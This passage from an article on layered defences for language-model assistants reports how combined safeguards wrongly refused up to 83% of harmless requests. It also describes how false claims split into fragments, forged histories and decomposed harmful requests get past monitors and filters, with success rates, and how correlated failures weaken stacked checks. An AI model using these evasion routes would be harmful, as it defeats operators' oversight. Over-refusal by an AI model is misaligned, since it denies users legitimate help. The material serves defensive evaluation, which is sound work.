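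None of the checks in Giovanny and colleagues' own stack flagged any of the 120 sessions that used invented reasoning or a false claim split into fragments. In the shop, one message might mention a loyalty scheme, another that its members get 40% off, and a third that the customer is a member. Each could be true, and none gives an order. On Gemini, adoption of the false claim rose from 19.5% with three fragments to 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. With six fragments, adoption was lower on GLM, at 17.7%. The invented reasoning never worked on either model.

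Harmful requests can be split in the same way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines a decomposition attack as a series of requests that together achieve a harmful aim, although none does so alone. Only a monitor that checks the whole conversation can detect this, and it may also flag honest people whose conversations follow a similar course. Giovanny and colleagues cite a monitor that separated attacks from harmless sessions almost perfectly in tests, then flagged nearly all harmless use that followed the same pattern as the attacks.

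### A planted falsehood is not a jailbreak

The low rates for edited histories don't show that forged turns are harmless, because the test measures whether models adopt false claims, not whether they comply with harmful requests. Some of the failures it counts are also debatable, since its overriding instruction described a hypothetical exercise and a model that went along with it was arguably doing what the user had asked.

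The comparison leaves out length limits, paraphrasing and trained classifiers like Anthropic's, and it has no session with hundreds of invented examples. The researchers also built the stack of checks that performed well, though they guarded against favouring it by setting most of their targets in advance, releasing their code and reporting a target they missed. They wanted the checks to add less than 5% to the median response time, but measured 12% on Gemini and 14% on GLM. They added the gates later and label those results exploratory.

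Defences generally work less well when attackers adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that, on one small model, the strongest attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when the attacks were fixed and 41.8% when they could adapt.

### What does a second defence add?

Developers often combine defences on the assumption that their failures multiply. If each of two defences lets 10% of attacks through, the pair should let through only 1%. This is true if their failures are independent. In general, with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between the failures:

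share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two defences each fail against 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, both fail against 1% of attacks. A correlation of 0.4 between their failures raises that to 4.6%. With a correlation of 1, it is 10%, so the second defence adds nothing.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards alone and in pairs on 560 actions by AI agents that ought to be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% alone. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one judge together missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus a judge to 1.8 to 2.1, depending on how Yang counted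 cases passed to a human.

Adding a different kind of defence therefore seems better than adding another judge. But making one defence more accurate may not improve the combination. Extra rules cut the rule set's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through. Yang's test also had no attacker trying to get past the rules. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar collection.

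Combining safeguards can add little protection against an attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked combinations of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old model with weak safety training. None of the four pairs they tried let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone. Six safeguards together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone and the 47% predicted from testing each safeguard separately.

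The seventh safeguard, a trained guard model, provided most of the protection. It let through 3.0% of attacks by itself and 2.3% with the other six, a difference that could easily be chance. The guard model alone left 26% of harmless requests unanswered, while the full combination left 83%. Counting every request that at least one safeguard refused separately would have predicted 60%. The additional refusals occurred because some safeguards changed the prompt or the way the model generated its reply. The guard's 3.0% also depended on the attack, since a different automated attacker got through 19% of the time.

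These numbers would differ on a current model, but they are a good reason to test a combination of defences as a whole, on honest requests as well as attacks.

A digest combines with a text filter differently, because it stops one route completely and leaves the others open. Suppose half of the shop's attackers edit the stored history, half paste a transcript, and a filter misses 10% of both kinds. Adding the digest stops all the edits, so only the pasted transcripts that the filter misses get through, which are 5% of all attacks. Once every attacker switches to pasting, 10% get through again. The digest is still worth having, because without it attackers could choose whichever route the filter handled worse.
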